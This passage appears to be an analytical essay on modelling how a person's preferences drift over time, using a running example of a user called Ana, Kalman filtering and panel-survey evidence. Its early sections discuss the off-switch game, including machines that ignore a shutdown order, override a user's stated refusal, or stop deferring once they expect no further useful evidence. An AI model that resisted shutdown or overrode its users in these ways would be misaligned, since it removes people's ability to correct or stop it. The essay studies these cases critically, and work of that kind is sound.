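Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't give this formula, but we can derive it by taking their result for a person who sometimes errs and letting the errors shrink to zero. The formula multiplies the chance that the machine's own choice would be wrong by the average loss when it is wrong.

Suppose the action is to turn on a setting that gives Ana more privacy and less convenience, and its value to her is her current score. The estimate of that score is +5. Its variance is 10.2 just after she answers and grows by 4 each month.

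| Months since Ana's last answer | Chance that turning it on is wrong | Value of letting her decide (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 12 | 26% | 1.17 |
| 60 | 38% | 4.1 |

If Ana's preference were fixed, 36 answers would reduce s to 1 point, and letting her decide would then be worth about 0.00000005 points, however long the machine waited. If her preference moves, the value doesn't become negligible, because each new step brings back some of the uncertainty that her answers removed.

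A machine has to model that movement to benefit from it. If it averages her last 36 answers as though her preference were fixed and gets +5, it will calculate the same negligible value for asking her again, when the true value is about 0.9 points.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, machines with exaggerated uncertainty were more willing to wait but less useful. The loss of usefulness was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from. Machines were most useful when their stated uncertainty was correct.

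### Costly questions and mistaken answers

The off-switch game has no penalty for waiting. If interrupting Ana loses her half a point, and we consider only this decision, the assistant should act without asking until more than four months after her last answer. It should ask somewhat sooner if her answer will also guide later decisions. For someone with an estimated score of +15, letting her decide adds only 0.07 points even after a year, so interrupting her wouldn't be worthwhile. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on how far the off-switch result depends on its assumptions, describes a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate.

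People also make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate what the machine should do for any belief it holds and any probability that the person makes a mistake. By their result, one month after Ana's last answer, the machine should let her decide only if she makes the wrong choice less than 3% of the time. After twelve months, the limit is 16%.

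She is more likely to make a mistake when her score is close to zero. Suppose her decision about the setting is as noisy as her other answers, with a typical error of 6 points. One month after her last answer, letting her decide is worth −0.58 points, because the machine's estimate uses many answers, while her decision depends on her mood at the time. The value reaches zero after about six months and is +0.58 after twelve. People may think harder about a real decision than about a questionnaire, which would reduce the noise and make the value reach zero sooner.

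A machine could instead ask Ana and treat her reply as one more piece of evidence. If asking is free, its value is never negative. After twelve months it is worth 0.68 points, slightly more than obeying her. But the machine isn't deferring to Ana, because it can still override her reply. When she answered −5 a month after her previous answer, the estimate fell only to +2.2, so the machine would turn the setting on even though she had in effect just said no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this kind of override in some cases, such as when a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool gives the child no off switch. It is much harder to justify for an adult like Ana, particularly if the machine has misjudged how noisy her answers are.

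*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about people who reason imperfectly. It proves that a machine dealing with such a person leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Ana's noisy decisions illustrate that uncertainty alone may not be enough.

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a machine with code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the code was written for. The value of running the code is:

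| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the machine always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the other, riskier code. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the best policy less deferential. An assistant that knows more than Ana about an app's security is in a similar position, and it still has that advantage after her preferences change.

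### When there is nothing left to learn

A machine needs to ask repeatedly about a preference that keeps changing, but the original off-switch game is played only once. Repeating the game gives the machine a reason to stay on. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 to the person and the other +1. The machine proposes the first and the person orders it to shut down. The machine learns that the first action is bad, but it ignores the order so that it can propose the second. The essay's remedy is to also let the person reply "wait", which asks for another proposal. If she has this option and still orders a shutdown, the machine has no reason to disobey, as long as it assumes that she doesn't make mistakes.

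The objection known as fully updated deference is that a machine that defers only because it is uncertain could resist being switched off, learn everything it can about the person and then act on its own conclusions. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the objection. Russell replies that a machine with a suitably broad starting belief would remain cautious, ask permission and keep observing. He thinks it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one. Yudkowsky answers that the machine will stop deferring once it expects no further useful evidence, even if it isn't certain, and that any learning rule people now know how to write down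 would by then have settled on the wrong values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement is over whether the machine's model of what people want could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct.

A random walk weakens one step of the objection. Ana's score moves every month, so the machine never runs out of useful evidence, and her next answer always has some value. But the machine needs only her answers for this, and it can collect them without letting her switch it off. It might even have a stronger reason to stay on, since it could then follow her preference as it changes. (It could also try to change her preference, which is a separate danger.)

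Allowing for change in Ana's preferences doesn't correct a mistaken model. Suppose the assistant's questions really measure how much Ana trusts one company, and the assistant takes this for her preference for privacy. It will track that trust accurately for years and remain properly uncertain about its latest value, while being wrong about what she wants. The variance P doesn't include this error, because it covers only errors that the model allows for. Ryan Carey made a broader form of this criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a reply to the off-switch paper. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. Such a system might need only one small, verified component to work correctly, rather than the machine's entire model of what people want.

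## Lasting change versus return to a set point

The random walk assumes that changes in Ana's preference last. If they fade, her score keeps returning to a set point, and her long-run average predicts her future score better than her latest answer does. The main evidence comes from panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions several times.

### Two forecasts for Ana

In the mean-reverting model, Ana keeps a fraction φ of her distance from the set point m each month. After h months she has kept φʰ of it on average, so the best forecast of her score is

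m + φʰ × (present score − m)

The random steps still add uncertainty, but only up to a limit. Each month multiplies the existing variance by φ² and adds σ². The variance v stops growing when v = φ²v + σ², which gives

v = σ²/(1 − φ²)

With σ² = 4 and φ = 0.9, v is 21 (a typical distance of 4.6 points).

Suppose her set point is −3, slightly on the side of convenience, and news of a data leak has pushed her score up to +5. Half of the 8-point gap closes in about six and a half months.

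| Months from now | Forecast, random walk | Forecast, set point at −3 | Chance of a negative score, random walk | Chance of a negative score, set point at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +4.2 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 3 | +5 | +2.8 | 7% | 18% |
| 12 | +5 | −0.7 | 24% | 57% |
| 60 | +5 | −3.0 | 37% | 74% |

An assistant that modelled Ana's preferences as a random walk would still be protecting her privacy a year later, when she would probably prefer convenience again.

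### The three-wave test

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether changes in people's survey answers last. They used the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults three times each, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. The 183 items they studied included opinions on abortion and public spending, and habits such as going to church.

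They compared two models. In the "active updating" model, each answer starts from the previous one and adds something new, which stays. In the "settled dispositions" model, everyone has a fixed tendency and the answers scatter around it. If people update, the second answer is the best predictor of the third, and the first answer adds nothing. If people are settled, the first two answers are equally good evidence of the fixed tendency, so their average is the best predictor. To see which is closer to the truth, fit

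predicted third answer = a + β × [w × second answer + (1 − w) × first answer]

Kiley and Vaisey call the weight φ, but this section calls it w because φ means something else in the mean-reverting model. Pure updating gives w = 1, and settled dispositions give w = 0.5. The other parameter, β, measures how well the first two answers together predict the third.

Fixing w at 0.5 gave the better model for 75 of the 183 items once the comparison penalised the extra parameter. Most estimates of w were between 0.5 and 0.6.

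One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its w was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they all had fixed tendencies, about half (129) would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, because the unusual answer is equally likely to have come first or second. The actual number was 147, and the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only sign of lasting change. By this count, most items showed lasting change in less than 1% of the sample, and none in more than 5%.

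The active updating model is broader than a random walk. It doesn't require the new influences to average to zero, so it also covers people who all move steadily in one direction. Evidence against updating therefore also counts against a random walk, but finding that people do update may not support one.

### How noise hides a random walk

The main objection to this test is that response noise makes a true random walk look settled. After Ana's first answer, an observer who knew little about her beforehand has an error variance of 36. Two years of steps add 24σ². The best weight on her second answer is then the gain of the Kalman filter:

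w = (36 + 24σ²)/(72 + 24σ²)

With σ² = 4, w is 0.79, although every change in Ana's preference lasts. With σ² = 0.5, w is only 0.57, which is typical of the survey's items. Even a preference that moves this slowly changes by about 11 points in twenty years, so a score of +5 has a 32% chance of turning negative.

The table also gives results for a lower noise variance of 9, which the observer would get by averaging four questions with independent noise.

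| How the preference changes | w with noise variance 36 | w with noise variance 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Returns to a set point (σ² = 4, φ = 0.9) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random walk, σ² = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Random walk, σ² = 4 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Noise also distorts the count of people who changed. Suppose 1,000 people have scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and they answer yes whenever their score plus noise is above zero. Everyone's score follows a random walk with σ² = 0.5. About 251 people would change their answer between the first two interviews, and 137 of them would repeat the new answer in the third. That is only 11 more than half of the 251, so the count would put the share of people who changed at about 1%, even though everyone's score changed. With σ² = 4, the share would be nearly 5%.

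Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that noise pushes w towards 0.5. They describe their method as a search for any evidence of updating, and point out that it can find such evidence even when answers are very noisy. Their best reply comes from scales that combine several related questions, such as six on abortion. Combining questions cancels some of the noise, so w should have been higher for the scales if noise had been obscuring a random walk. The scales were more predictable than the single questions but showed no more updating.

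This is good evidence against a fast random walk hidden by noise, but it has two gaps. A respondent's mood may affect all their answers, in which case combining the questions removes little noise. If the preference behind each question follows its own independent walk, combining the questions cancels the steps along with the noise and leaves w unchanged.

Kiley and Vaisey also found that w correlated at only 0.165 with published estimates of each item's reliability. If noise were the main reason for low values of w, w should have been clearly lower for the noisier items. But items also differ in how much people really change, which would weaken the correlation, and some methods of estimating reliability treat real change as noise.

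The results limit how fast a random walk could move. If w is at most 0.6, the variance of two years' change is at most half the noise variance. With noise like Ana's, σ² is then at most 0.75 a month. So on most of these questions, people either have set points or change much more slowly than Ana.

### A second test of the same answers

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, re-examined the same 183 items with a method that uses the pattern of all three answers instead of only predicting the third. They analysed the three groups of respondents separately, which gave 536 combinations of item and group. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of these combinations, the active updating model fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

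For 69 items, the data favoured settled dispositions in all three groups, though one sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly assigns these items to active updating. The data favoured updating in all three groups for only three items: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. The gun item is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

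But this test doesn't separate a set point from a slow random walk either. In a random walk with noise, the first answer has the same covariance with the second as with the third, because the later steps are independent of it. The second and third answers have a larger covariance, because both include the steps taken between the first two interviews. Vaisey and Kiley's settled model can reproduce this pattern, since it lets the first answer depend less on the fixed tendency than the other two do. The only feature of the walk it can't reproduce is the growing spread of the answers. Their simplest updating models fit a noisy walk worse than the settled model does, because they carry each answer's noise forward into the next.

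A stricter and more informative version of the settled model treats all three answers as the same fixed tendency plus noise of constant size. It fitted acceptably in 83% of the combinations, with a misfit below 0.08 on a standard measure where zero is perfect. If the 1,000 people above gave numerical answers, this misfit would be about 0.25 with σ² = 4, but only 0.06 with σ² = 0.5. The strict test therefore also makes a random walk as fast as Ana's unlikely for most items, but it doesn't rule out a slow one.

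### Longer records

Four years may be too short to see slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels from five countries and 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. It found that people change in lasting ways throughout adulthood, though the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year.

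Lersch's preferred model gives each person a straight line with its own slope. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, the settled dispositions model for 112, and the active updating model for none.

The success of the straight lines is evidence that changes last, but it doesn't show that people follow steady trends. If we fit a straight line to each of many long random walks, the lines together account for about 60% of the walks' variation around their own averages, even though none of the walks has a trend.

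Edelmann and colleagues argue that asking how much people change is more useful than asking whether they do. For 609 items from seven panels, including all of those used in the earlier studies, they fitted a straight line to each person's answers. They split the systematic variation in the answers into stable differences between people and change within people. Change within people made up 9.4% of this variation for the median item and 26% at most.

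Even small shares like these can correspond to large changes. Someone whose preference moves steadily by an amount D has a variance of D²/12 around their own midpoint, so a share of 9.4% corresponds to a typical change of about one between-person standard deviation over the course of a panel. The true figure would be somewhat lower if there were only a few interviews or if the lines were partly fitted to noise. Edelmann and colleagues also cite a much smaller figure from Lersch, an average change of 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If rises and falls cancel in that average, we can infer little from it about how far individuals move.

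The result most relevant to the random walk is that the share of variation that came from change was larger when people were observed for longer on the same question. When Edelmann and colleagues left out each person's last interview, this share was lower on nearly all items. Lasting changes would produce this pattern. If people returned quickly to fixed set points, the share should fall as the record gets longer.

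Another test uses the order of the answers. If each person has a fixed tendency and independent noise, shuffling their answers should make no difference. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) tested this on a US panel that began in 1968 by counting runs, or unbroken stretches of similar answers. The real records had fewer runs than any of 10,000 shuffled versions, so answers close together in time tended to be alike. The model also failed for each of the 25 items with enough data to test separately. Lasting changes would produce this result, but so would changes that take several years to fade, or a trend shared by the whole population.

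Gelastopoulos and colleagues also question what a set point is. In their model, everybody starts out the same and each new answer depends on the average of the person's earlier answers, so early chance differences persist. They prove that this model produces exactly the same pattern of answers as one in which people have settled dispositions, so it is impossible to distinguish the two from survey records. Both models give the same forecast for Ana, but only in the first could a few different experiences early on have given her another long-run average.

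Studies of values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or success, also find some long-run change. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed a national sample for 11 years. People who joined before their fifties moved towards more social values, and after that age most values seemed to stabilise. Some of this movement is predictable from age, so that part isn't a random walk. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports that a more recent study also found some change that was predictable from age.

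The typical path can differ between periods. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes German surveys from the early 1990s in which family values peaked around age 30 and were less important by around 60. In the 2004 and 2008 surveys, family values stayed fairly stable after the peak. The same article describes an Australian study that measured adults' values twice, two years apart. The two measurements correlated at 0.58 for self-direction and 0.26 for power. With only two measurements, such low correlations could come from noise, temporary changes or lasting ones.

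The strongest support for a random walk over decades comes from the Supreme Court. Lei and Rodriguez estimate that justices keep 0.976 of their distance from a set point each term. At that rate, half the distance remains after about 28 terms, which is longer than most careers on the Court, so the set point has little effect on how justices' preferences change.

### Many small changes or a few large ones

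Even when a panel shows that a population has changed, it may not show how individuals changed. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) examined three interviews about legalising marijuana, conducted over a period when support for legalisation grew greatly among Americans. They ran a million simulations with different assumptions about how many people changed, how far, in which direction and how reliably the survey measured their views. They kept the 911 simulations that came closest to the real data.

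The direction of change was fairly consistent across the simulations. In the median simulation, 82% of the people who changed had moved towards legalisation. But the number of people who changed, and how far they moved, varied widely. A small shift in most people fitted the data as well as a large shift in a few.

The researchers then simulated data in which they knew who had changed, and tried to identify those people from their answers. Even though they knew exactly how the data had been generated, they found only 43% of the true changers in the marijuana case and 36% in a similar case about abortion. They found 61% in a case modelled on a 17-interview study of attitudes to spending on immigration control. Across 360 other scenarios, the share they found ranged from 8% to 74%, and was higher with more interviews and more reliable questions.

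Each simulated person changed at most once, so the simulations did not include random walks. But a step variance estimated from pooled answers also cannot distinguish a few people changing a lot from everyone changing a little. For example, it is the same whether one person in 16 moves by 2 standard deviations or everyone moves by half a standard deviation.

Knowing about major events in people's lives doesn't help much in predicting how their political views will change. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) estimated the effects of marriage, first parenthood, the end of a marriage, starting work, unemployment and retirement on 40 political measures in Germany, Switzerland and the UK. The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, though starting work shifted some views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10. Yet when Keskintürk fitted a line to each person's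 answers, a third of the lines rose or fell by more than 0.25. Some of that movement is noise, but the real change is mostly unpredictable to an observer who knows only about these six events, as the random walk assumes.

### Where the walk is a fair approximation

The random walk works well over periods that are short compared with the time a change takes to fade. If changes in Ana's preferences take six months to fade by half, the walk is adequate for a month or two. If they take decades, as they seem to for judges, it is adequate for most of a career.

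For most attitudes of American adults, the best forecast two years ahead is close to an average of past answers. The survey evidence can't show whether this is because people have set points or because they change very slowly, but in either case forecasters should give old answers nearly as much weight as new ones. The evidence for lasting change is stronger over a decade or more, so answers that old should count for less.

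A two-part model may describe this better than a pure random walk or a fixed set point. Ana's set point could follow a slow random walk, while her current score moves around it and keeps returning to it. An observer who estimated σ² from a few months of answers would mistake temporary movements for lasting ones. With σ² = 4, the typical change over ten years is 22 points under a pure random walk. If the same steps fade with φ = 0.9 and the set point moves with a step variance of 0.5 a month, the typical change is about 9 points.

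Age matters for some preferences. Kiley and Vaisey found some updating on 108 items. The amount differed fairly consistently by age on 22 of these, and younger respondents updated more on 14 of the 22. The evidence of updating disappeared after age 30 for whether people can be trusted and for whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative. Older people updated more on a few questions, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because these questions become pressing only later in life. Education may matter too. Edelmann and colleagues found that, on more than 80% of the items in the General Social Survey, change accounted for a larger share of the variation among Americans without a college degree than among those with one.

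Lasting change is also more common for some preferences than for others. Kiley and Vaisey found more of it in party membership, churchgoing and going to bars, and suggest that other people and institutions help keep such changes in place. Answers to all six of their questions on gay rights showed some updating, in a period when the issue was prominent and political leaders were changing their positions. Views on gender, race and civil liberties mostly looked settled.

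Sometimes people's answers change because the thing they are judging has changed. Confidence in the US executive branch had the highest w of all 183 items. Its w was 0.95 for the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of a change of president, but 0.57 for the group interviewed entirely under Barack Obama. Ana's answers about a company could shift in the same way after a takeover, even if she values privacy as much as before.

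None of these surveys followed a preference quite like Ana's. Her general attitude to privacy may behave like the settled opinions, while her privacy settings may behave more like the gun, staying as they are until she changes them. An assistant that infers her preference from her settings could then mistake an old choice she has never revisited for a lasting change of mind.

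## Trends, jumps and other predictable change

Preferences can also depart from a random walk because the next step is partly predictable. Ana might care a little more about privacy with each year of age, or a little less each time an app rewards her for sharing data. Her preference might also stay the same for years and then jump. A series of small steps would be the wrong description of that change, even if nobody could predict its direction.

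### A steady trend

Suppose Ana's monthly steps average μ = +0.5 points instead of zero, while their random part is still typically 2 points. The trend's total effect, μt, catches up with the typical random movement, σ√t, at

t = (σ/μ)² = (2/0.5)² = 16 months

Before then, chance moves her score more than the trend does. After five years the trend has added 30 points, about twice the typical random movement.

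A filter that assumes no trend falls behind. Let b be the average gap between Ana's true score and the estimate just after she answers. Over the next month the gap grows by μ, and her next answer closes a share α of it, where α is the filter's settled gain of 0.28. Once the gap has stopped growing,

b = (1 − α)(b + μ), so b = μ(1 − α)/α = 1.3 points

This hardly affects the estimate of her present score, whose typical error rises from 3.2 points to 3.4. The effect on forecasts is larger: a forecast for next year will be too low by 7.3 points on average, and its typical error rises from 7.6 points to 10.5. Raising the gain to 0.5 would reduce the lag to half a point, but the added noise would raise the typical error in the present estimate to 3.7 points. If the observer knows μ, it is better to add it to the estimate each month before looking at the new answer.

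### What people expect of themselves

An observer who suspects a trend could ask Ana where she expects to be in ten years. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked people aged 18 to 68 similar questions. In one study, 7,519 people completed a short questionnaire about their present personality. Some then completed it again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years. People predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from that same decade of life. The results were similar for values and for favourite music, food, holidays, hobbies and best friends.

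The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg soon pointed out a flaw, which a random walk makes easy to see. Ana's score typically changes by 22 points in ten years, but she doesn't know in which direction. Her best prediction of her future score is therefore +5, the same as today, and the study would record that she expected no change. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), on the blog Psychological Statistics, gives a similar example and adds that the illusion largely disappeared when Ellenberg's readers reanalysed the data, though they could do this for only some of the data sets.

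The questions about favourites have a related problem. If each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, the best guess for each one is "the same", so a sensible person predicts no changes, while people looking back will remember two on average.

Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and again people expected less change than they remembered. People can answer this question without predicting a direction of change, although they may answer it by picturing one particular future self. Quoidbach and colleagues also used a US survey, MIDUS, that had measured the same people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The two measurements agreed about as well as present and remembered personality did in Quoidbach and colleagues' own study (0.52 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect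 agreement). Present and predicted personality agreed better, at 0.65. But the two studies used different questionnaires, as Jarrett notes in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013).

In a final study, people would pay 61% more for a concert in ten years by their current favourite band than for a concert next week by their favourite band from ten years ago. Under a random walk, the current band will probably stop being their favourite, but their expected liking for it stays the same. The higher price would therefore be a mistake only if liking for favourites predictably fades. Jarrett thinks the comparison is unfair anyway, because people already know how the old band's later albums turned out.

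Following the same people over time is a better test. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On most measures, about as many students' scores rose as fell, and by similar amounts, so the average change was near zero. Yet the students predicted improvement. Those whose personality ratings later fell by an average of 12 points on a 100-point scale had predicted a rise of 4, and those whose ratings rose by 13 had predicted a rise of 8. The predictions contained some information about direction, though noise may explain part of it, because a student whose first rating was unusually low that day would probably predict a rise and then show one.

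People in these studies also underestimated how much their answers would change. But the measured changes include response noise, which nobody can predict. Noise probably accounts for some of the apparent underestimation, because the only measure that didn't show the general pattern was a ten-item personality questionnaire, which was more reliable than the five-item version.

Life satisfaction has a longer record than preferences do, though it isn't itself a preference. *Realism and Illusion in Americans' Temporal Views of Their Life Satisfaction* (Lachman, Röcke and colleagues, 2008) found that young adults expected their lives to improve and older adults expected decline, while actual ratings changed little over eight to ten years. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) added a third round of the same survey and found that average satisfaction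 was flat over about 18 years, although it rose for 36% of people, was stable for 34% and fell for 30%. Many of those changes were probably temporary, since the paper's correlations imply a mean squared difference of about 2.2 between ratings nine years apart and only about 2.5 between ratings eighteen years apart.

Ana's own forecast is therefore poor evidence of a trend. Her age may help a little, since the long Dutch study found that some values shift with age. Her age is more useful for estimating the size of her steps. In all three areas that Quoidbach and colleagues studied, older people reported and predicted less change, which suggests that σ² should fall with age.

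### A research idea rated twice

Answers can also appear to have a trend over a few weeks. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically 23 days apart. A language model wrote six of the ideas each time. The seventh, a control based on a published paper, stayed the same, but its average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10.

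The rise is weak evidence of a trend. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, and whether it was statistically significant depended on how the researchers treated outliers. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to count as a real change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scientists' standards moved, but noise alone could produce this much variation. The study has no separate measure of noise because nobody rated the control twice in one session. The number of days between the ratings did not predict the shift. The weights the scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

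Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first set of ratings to tune their system for selecting ideas. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on the control, the difference became a loss of 0.16, and they concluded that the gain had disappeared. But the confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the result is also consistent with a real gain of 0.29.

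The repeated control is still useful. Ratings might rise because people have got used to the questions, or because a run of weak ideas makes the control look better. Both effects are partly predictable, and neither is a change in what the person values. If Ana's privacy ratings rise, her observer can check whether her ratings on an unrelated, unchanged question rose too.

### Habit, satiation and learning

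Ana's own behaviour can make her next step predictable. Suppose a month of using a private messaging app raises her score by half a point on average, and a month of using a less private one lowers it by half a point. This habit gives her score a trend whose direction depends on her recent choices, so an observer who records which app she uses can forecast the direction. If two people start with the same score but choose different apps, their scores will tend to diverge.

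Satiation lowers a preference instead, and the effect usually fades. Suppose each request for permission to use her data tires Ana of the subject and lowers her score by 1 point, and half of the drop is gone by the next day. After eight requests in one day her score is 8 points lower, and the next day it should rise by 4. An observer who only asks her at the end of such days will underestimate her preference every time, and collecting more such answers won't correct this.

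People may also be learning what they like. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a listener who can't know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they try it. An observer who knows that most people like an app without advertisements more than they expected to can predict that Ana probably will too.

People's choices while they are learning can reveal preferences that their later choices don't. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two actions, each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. Someone who knows these odds has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. But a beginner who gets an apple and then repeats the same action has shown that they like apples.

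The observer has to know that the person is learning, though. Giles and Chan simulated learners on a small grid with 25 possible sets of rewards. When the observer's model assumed settled behaviour, the probability of the true set was barely above its initial 4%, even after 181 attempts. In one case where the model allowed for learning, that probability was at least 20% over a wide range of incorrect settings for the learning rule. Early behaviour was the most misleading, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording their choices.

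### Jumps

Suppose a data leak raises Ana's score by 20 points overnight. The Kalman filter closes 28% of the gap with each answer, so its estimate is still 10 points too low after two months and takes seven months to cover 90% of the distance. This makes the sudden change look gradual. Using later answers to refine past estimates makes this worse in one respect, because it also spreads the jump backwards in time. The refined estimate for the month before the leak would be 8 points too high.

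Because the steps are normally distributed, the log-probability of a step falls with the square of its size, by step²/(2σ²). With σ² = 4, one step of 20 lowers the log-probability by 50, while ten steps of 2 lower it by only 5 in total. Ten small steps are therefore vastly more likely under the model than one large one, and the model infers a large step only if the answers rule out everything else.

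One repair is to give the steps a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large steps are rare but not practically impossible. Suppose Ana has a 1% chance each month of an extra jump, typically of 20 points, and her next three answers are each 20 points above the old estimate. After the first answer, the probability that she has jumped is only about 10%, because an unusually noisy answer is still more likely. It rises to 43% after the second and 67% after the third. By then the estimate has moved 17 points, compared with 12.6 for the ordinary filter. Reuning and colleagues' model of the Supreme Court uses steps of this general kind.

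A change-point model keeps the preference constant between jumps. After detecting a jump, the observer discards the earlier answers and estimates the preference from later ones. Shephard's model, in which σ² varies over time, suits someone who has unsettled periods rather than single jumps.

### Moods and cycles

Discarding old answers is a mistake if Ana switches back and forth. Suppose her score is +9 when she is worried about privacy and +1 when she is relaxed, and each month she has a 10% chance of switching. Her long-run average of +5 describes neither mood. When she is worried, the best forecast is 8.2 for next month and 5.3 for a year from now. If she becomes worried again after a relaxed year, the observer's most useful data are her answers from the previous worried period. The model therefore needs to store both levels and estimate which one applies.

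With a yearly cycle, even the timing of the changes is predictable. If Ana's score rises 6 points above its usual level every December, when she shops online most, and falls 6 points below it every June, the ordinary filter captures only about half of the swing, six weeks late. The cycle alone causes errors of up to 4.3 points, in the same months every year. It is also visible in the graph of squared differences. If her score takes its usual random steps on top of the cycle, the mean squared difference between answers is 168 at a gap of six months and 120 at twelve, whereas under a random walk it would keep rising as the gap grows. An observer with several years of answers can estimate an average for each month of the year and subtract it before running the filter.

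### Why bursts can be easier than gradual change

Keskin and Zeevi found in *Chasing Demand* that sudden jumps in demand can cause smaller losses than gradual change, even though a jump makes old data worthless at once. They studied a seller who sets a price in each of T periods while customers' demand changes, with a fixed limit on the total squared change. If the change can be gradual, every pricing method has a worst-case loss at least of order T^(2/3). If each change has a known minimum size, some method has a worst-case loss at most of order T^(1/2) log T, which eventually grows more slowly.

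A seller can detect a large change in demand but may never notice a series of tiny ones. For gradual change, Keskin and Zeevi give older sales less weight or drop them after a certain time. For sudden changes, the seller regularly tries two test prices, compares average sales with those from earlier tests, and discards the old data only when the difference is large.

Ana's preference could also change in one jump of 20 points or in 100 monthly steps of 2 points. The squared changes add up to 400 in both cases. If her preference is fixed before and after the jump, an observer who has detected the jump can average every later answer, and the error in the estimate keeps shrinking. With the 100 small steps, the error never falls below about 3 points.

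Ignoring constants, T^(1/2) log T is smaller than T^(2/3) only beyond about 24 million periods, so the comparison of growth rates doesn't apply to records as short as Ana's. The limit on total squared change allows only a fixed number of bursts, however long the record. In a random walk the total squared change grows in proportion to time, and Keskin and Zeevi prove that the worst-case loss must then do the same.

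### Reading the forecast errors

If the random walk is right, the gaps between Ana's answers and the filter's forecasts should average zero, have a typical size of 7.1 points and be unrelated to one another. Different failures leave different patterns:

| Pattern in the forecast errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The average stays above or below zero for years | Trend |
| One very large error, then smaller ones in the same direction | Jump |
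| One very large error, then a small one in the opposite direction | An unusually noisy answer |
| Errors in the same direction at the same time each year | Yearly cycle |
| Neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, but the average is zero | Assumed σ² too low |
| Neighbouring errors tend to have opposite signs | Assumed σ² too high |

These patterns also appear by chance. In five years of monthly answers, there is about a 60% chance of at least one run of six errors with the same sign, even if the model is perfect. If the observer averages the errors for each calendar month, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the twelve averages will be more than two standard errors from zero. Very large errors are better evidence against the model, because under the normal distribution an error of more than 21 points should occur only about once in 30 years.

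A trend like Ana's is the hardest to detect. With μ = 0.5, the forecast errors average 1.8 points, so about 60% of them are positive instead of 50%. The observer would need more than five years of monthly answers before that average was two standard errors from zero.

### When to add a trend

Even if a person's preferences have no trend, so that their true average step is zero, two years of monthly answers will typically give an estimated trend of about 0.5 points a month, up or down. Adding this estimated trend to the model will improve its fit to those two years but make its forecasts worse.

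For n monthly answers from someone like Ana, the variance of the estimated trend is about σ²/(n − 6). The 6 is the price of her response noise. Using the estimate improves forecasts on average only if this variance is smaller than μ², which means

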